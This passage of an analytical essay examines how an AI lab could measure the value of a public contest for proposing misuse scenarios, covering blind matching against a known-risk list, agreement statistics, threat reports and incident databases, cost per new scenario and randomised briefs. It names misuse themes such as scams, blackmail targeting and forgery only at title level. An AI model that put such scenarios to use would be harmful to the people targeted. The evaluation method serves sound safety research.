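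New tests and safeguards are closer to what the lab paid for, but the lab itself decides how many to build. Busy engineers may ignore a good scenario, and a manager who wants the contest to look worthwhile can order a quick test for a poor scenario. Engineers might also have built some of the tests without the contest. Before it opens, they can list the tests they plan to build in the coming year, and the lab can then count only tests that aren't on the list.

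A safeguard may prevent what looks like the strongest evidence for a scenario, which is real misuse, so the better the lab uses the entries, the more worthless they look. Suppose the contest finds 12 new scenarios, and each has a 10% chance of turning up in real misuse within two years if the lab does nothing. The chance that none turns up is 28%. If the lab builds safeguards against nine of them and cuts the chance for each of those to 2%, the chance that none turns up rises to 61%.

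The lab can partly correct for this by also counting blocked attempts, but many attempts are hard to recognise. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text.

Real misuse also tends to confirm ordinary scenarios. WPTV's *Evolution, not revolution*, a news story about the same OpenAI report, explains that attackers mostly used ChatGPT to improve tactics they already had. An entry about a slightly better scam is therefore more likely to come true than a strange one, but it is also less likely to be new to the lab. The three counts measure different things, so the lab should report them separately.

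### Matching entries without knowing their source

The staff who checked finalists against the list during judging knew that every scenario came from the contest, and may have hoped to find new ones. For the final count, the lab should use two new coders and mix the 60 finalists' scenarios with others. The invented lab adds 30 reworded scenarios from its own list and 30 from the other sources described below. An editor puts all 120 into the same format. Without knowing where any scenario came from, the coders compare each one with the list, again looking at its hard step and the way past it.

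The reworded scenarios show how often coders overlook a match. Even a small error rate matters because most finalists will already be on the list. If 48 of the 60 are on it and a coder overlooks one match in ten, about five known scenarios will be counted as new, alongside only 12 that are new.

Suppose both coders call nine finalists new and 45 known, and they split on the other six, three each way. They agree on 90%, but two people who each called a fifth of the entries new at random would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

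κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

The lab should publish the coders' kappa and the range from the nine scenarios both coders called new to the 15 that at least one did. It should also publish the number left after an outsider settles the disagreements. Near-copies should be counted as one scenario.

The rule for deciding whether an entry matches a known scenario can change the result more than the coders do. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents in which AI caused harm with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. When they sorted both into 24 types of risk, they found that for 50% of the incidents, the company had not disclosed the relevant type either before or after. The figure fell to 42% with seven broader types, and to 26% when any disclosed AI harm counted as a match. A lab could make its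 contest look better or worse by choosing the rule afterwards, so it should fix the rule in advance and also report the result under a looser one.

Allmendinger and colleagues used two language models for most of their coding, which involved sorting passages by type of risk. The main model agreed closely with a human who labelled 100 passages blind (κ = 0.89). A model could therefore serve as a third coder, though deciding whether two attacks depend on the same step is harder than sorting passages by risk.

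### Whether early ratings predict results

A lab will build tests mainly for the scenarios its judges liked, so it matters whether early opinions of an idea predict how it turns out. In *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2014) studied 160 household products from Quirky, a company that developed ideas sent in by the public, and asked people who didn't know the products to rate the original ideas. Products whose ideas consumers rated one standard deviation higher had about 50% higher sales, and ratings from as few as 20 consumers gave reliable predictions.

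Experts did less well than consumers. *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?* (Bettencourt, 2017) reports that experts' ratings of how many units each idea would sell were poor predictors of actual unit sales. Consumers had the advantage of being the people who would buy the products, and the equivalent panel for a misuse scenario would consist of criminals. Quirky had also chosen these products from a much larger number of ideas, so nobody knows how the rejected ones would have sold.

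*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a newer study, gives less reason for confidence. It randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or an AI model. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out, and other experts then reviewed the results blind. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. The AI ideas scored higher at first (5.4 out of 10, compared with 4.6) but slightly lower afterward (3.4, compared with 4.0), although the final gap could be due to chance.

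With 19 human ideas, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value between about −0.3 and 0.6. The reviewers' explanations are more informative. Before anyone had tried an idea, they often assumed it would work and asked how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they noticed missing comparisons and high costs. Judges of misuse scenarios can make the same assumption, which is another reason to test the hardest step before choosing winners.

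*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) checked 200 AI-written research ideas against papers published over the following 30 months. Among the 100 ideas from a system that had first read the literature, those that an AI judge rated as more novel were less likely to resemble later influential papers (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that the judge overvalued ideas that merely sounded novel, but acknowledges that the test is biased against unusual ideas, because even good ones are less likely to resemble anything published soon afterwards. A lab that checks strange scenarios against later misuse will have the same problem.

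### Looking back with threat reports and incident databases

Two years after the contest, the invented lab collects cases of real misuse that began after entries closed. Its coders check each case against the list and all 300 entries, because the judges may have rejected entries that later came true. Suppose they find 50 cases, of which 30 were on the list, four appear only in contest entries, and 16 appear in neither. The contest then caught four of the 20 cases not on the list, or 20%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. The 16 cases in neither may be the most useful result, because the lab can use them to decide where to look for entrants next time.

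AI companies' threat reports are the most detailed public source on known misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic warns that these are the most notable and novel cases it has found and "aren't typical misuse", so a lab that used only such reports would overestimate how inventive attackers are. Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned over a year gives a fuller picture, but only of computer attacks.

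Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages, so the step an entrant identified may have happened on another company's model.

Public databases cover more kinds of harm in less detail. In 2026 the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteer submissions, held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor, which sorts news reports automatically, held 9,218. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six hurdles that an incident must clear to enter such a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and then the report has to be picked up for the database and judged relevant.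 If 60% of the incidents that reach each hurdle clear it, fewer than 5% clear all six.

Dramatic incidents reported in English are the most likely to be recorded in incident databases, while slow or diffuse harm seldom is. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists subtle persuasion among the harms that such records probably undercount. Checking a database would therefore confirm few of the persuasion scenarios that most of OpenAI's entrants sent, even if many came true. Official reporting rules don't fill this gap yet. Companies must report some serious incidents to European authorities, but those authorities don't have to publish the reports.

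Even a match isn't good evidence unless the source describes the attack in enough detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that incident databases mostly hold high-level information. An entry may record that a fraud used AI but not which step AI made easier.

### Cost per new scenario

The contest's cost includes staff time as well as prizes. The table uses the same rate as before, $100 an hour, and an assumed 400 hours for running the contest.

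| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Prizes and finalists' fees | $250,000 |
| Brief, legal advice, recruiting and identity checks (400 hours) | $40,000 |
| Judging (298 hours) | $29,800 |
| Blind matching and scoring afterwards (120 hours) | $12,000 |
| Forms from 100 paid people before the contest | $10,000 |
| Running AI models on the brief | $6,700 |
| Total | $348,500 |

A good yield would be 12 new scenarios, which is what the lab expected based on the paid forms, and a poor yield would be two. The table is based on the assumption that half of the new scenarios lead to a test, and it excludes the cost of building those tests.

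| Yield | New scenarios | Cost of each | New tests | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 12 | $29,000 | 6 | $58,000 |
| Poor | 2 | $174,000 | 1 | $348,500 |

The lab's target of eight new scenarios works out at about $44,000 each.

The cost of a new scenario depends mostly on how many the contest finds, and faster or slower judging would hardly change these figures. *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening* reports that software cut experts' work by 28.4% across 153 advertising contests, partly by learning from their past ratings. A lab running its first contest has no such ratings, and even the same saving would be worth less than $8,500. If judges spent 52.5 minutes on each long entry instead of 20, as reviewers did on average in the study by Si and colleagues, the total would rise by only about $15,000.

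### The same money spent elsewhere

The lab can't tell whether $29,000 is a good price without knowing what other methods would cost. Spending another $350,000 on each method would be the fairest comparison, but few labs would pay for it. Spending a tenth as much on each is more realistic.

| Alternative | What $35,000 buys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Two staff members for about four weeks | They know what the list's authors know |
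| Commissioned specialists | 20 people for ten hours each at $150 an hour, plus administration | The lab has to guess which fields matter |
| Structured expert elicitation | 30 people for seven hours each at $150 an hour, plus administration | Seeing the group's answers may make theirs more alike |

In the elicitation, experts would first propose scenarios while working alone, then spend two more rounds rating the scenarios on an anonymous list and adding new ones. The Delphi study of 272 experts used this method to rank known risks, but a lab looking for unknown risks depends most on the first round.

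The first few weeks of any search usually produce the easiest finds, so ten times the money will produce at most about ten times as many scenarios. A poor result in a small trial is therefore more informative than a good one. If the contest finds 12 new scenarios and the specialists find only one for $35,000, the specialists would probably have found fewer than 12 for the full sum. If they find four, the lab still doesn't know which method is better.

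On the invented lab's figures, paying people directly looks better than running a contest. Its 100 paid forms produced four new scenarios, or one for every $2,500. If 200 more people did as well, the lab would have 12 for $30,000, plus the cost of reading the forms. When the lab decided to go ahead with the contest, it compared the price of a new scenario with the scenario's value, but not with the price of getting one another way. A contest can still reach people whom the lab would never think of paying, and its finalists do far more work than a $100 form requires. But a lab with such a good pilot should buy another 200 forms before it announces any prizes.

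The internal team has to finish its own list of scenarios before any member reads an entry. *Crowding-Out or Crowding-In?* examined 185,681 ideas from employees of a large manufacturer and found that people produced 80% more ideas on days when they evaluated someone else's than on the day before. An internal list written after the contest would therefore be partly influenced by the entries.

To compare quality, new judges score the ten best scenarios from each of the four sources without knowing which source each one came from. *Ideation Arena* (2026) used a similar double-blind method, in which 105 researchers compared research proposals in pairs. It also tried 14 AI judges and found that none could reliably reproduce the researchers' preferences.

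Scoring can be unfair even after names are removed. Kornish and Jones (2021), in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, found that people rate an idea higher when it takes more words to express. ESMT Berlin (2023) describes research using LEGO data in which people judging early ideas relied on the author's status and careful presentation, which had little bearing on success. The editor should therefore cut every scenario to the same length and remove polish and clues to its origin. Even then, comparing ten scenarios from each source can reliably detect only a very large difference in average quality, about 1.25 standard deviations.

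### Randomised tests within the contest

A lab can also use its contest to learn how to run the next one, by comparing two versions of the brief. It randomly gives each version to half of the people who register and tells them that versions differ. Judges don't know which version an entrant saw. The lab should include everyone who registered in the comparison, even those who never submit an entry, because one version may discourage more people from entering.

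With n entrants in each group, the lab has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in shares of about

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the average of the two shares. The number 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of success. With 300 entrants, n is 150.

| Share of entries | With one version | Needed with the other |
|---|---|---|
| On a very crowded theme | 70% | 54% |
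| About forgery | 5% | 15% |
| New to the lab | 4% | 13% |

The experiment could therefore show whether an exclusion in the brief steers entrants away from a crowded theme, or whether the photocopier example triples the number of forgery scenarios. It is nearly useless for comparing how many new scenarios each version produces, which is the result the lab cares about most. For the lab to detect a difference reliably, one version would have to produce about 20 new scenarios and the other only six. If the counts were 12 and six, the lab would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. Detecting a doubling reliably would take about 1,100 entrants, or nearly four contests of this size.

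Average scores are no easier to compare, because judges' scores are noisy. With 150 entries in each group, the smallest detectable gap is about 0.32 standard deviations of the observed scores, but much of the spread in those scores is error. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) split experts' ratings of 98 research proposals into random halves and found that the halves correlated at only 0.26 for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility. If the lab's readers agreed that poorly and two of them scored each entry, the groups would have to differ by about half a standard deviation in true novelty, or about 0.7 in true plausibility, for the lab to detect the difference.

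Testing two prize structures is harder still, because the lab would have to run two separate prize funds of $125,000, and neither would match the contest it plans to hold. It would do better to randomise the brief, which costs almost nothing, and combine results with other organisers who test the same change. Any lab running such a test should name one main outcome in advance, because if it tests 20 outcomes with no real difference, on average one will look significant at the 5% level.

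### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's results page leaves most of these measures blank.

| Measure | What OpenAI disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| New scenarios | The contest surfaced "new types of risk" | A list fixed beforehand, the number of new scenarios and how anyone matched them |
| Tests and safeguards | It would improve testing and mitigation | Any test or safeguard that came from an entry |
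| Later real misuse | Nine winning titles | Entries detailed enough to match, and any later check |
| Agreement between judges | Four grading criteria | Scores and the number of judges |
| Cost per new scenario | Ten awards of $25,000 in credits | Staff time and the number of new scenarios |
| Comparison with other methods | Nothing | What staff or paid specialists produced for the same money |

Outsiders can't fill these gaps from the titles. One winner wrote about finding targets for blackmail and scams, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes several case studies of scams. This overlap doesn't show that the winner made a successful prediction, because criminals ran scams long before 2023 and the entry's title doesn't specify which step the winner thought AI would make easier.

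OpenAI could still do much of this work. It received hundreds of dated entries in 2023, and WPTV reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks between early 2024 and October 2025. Two coders could compare the entries with those cases and publish only the counts. This would show which entries came true, but the coders could identify which were new to OpenAI only if the company had also kept a dated record of the risks it knew about in October 2023.
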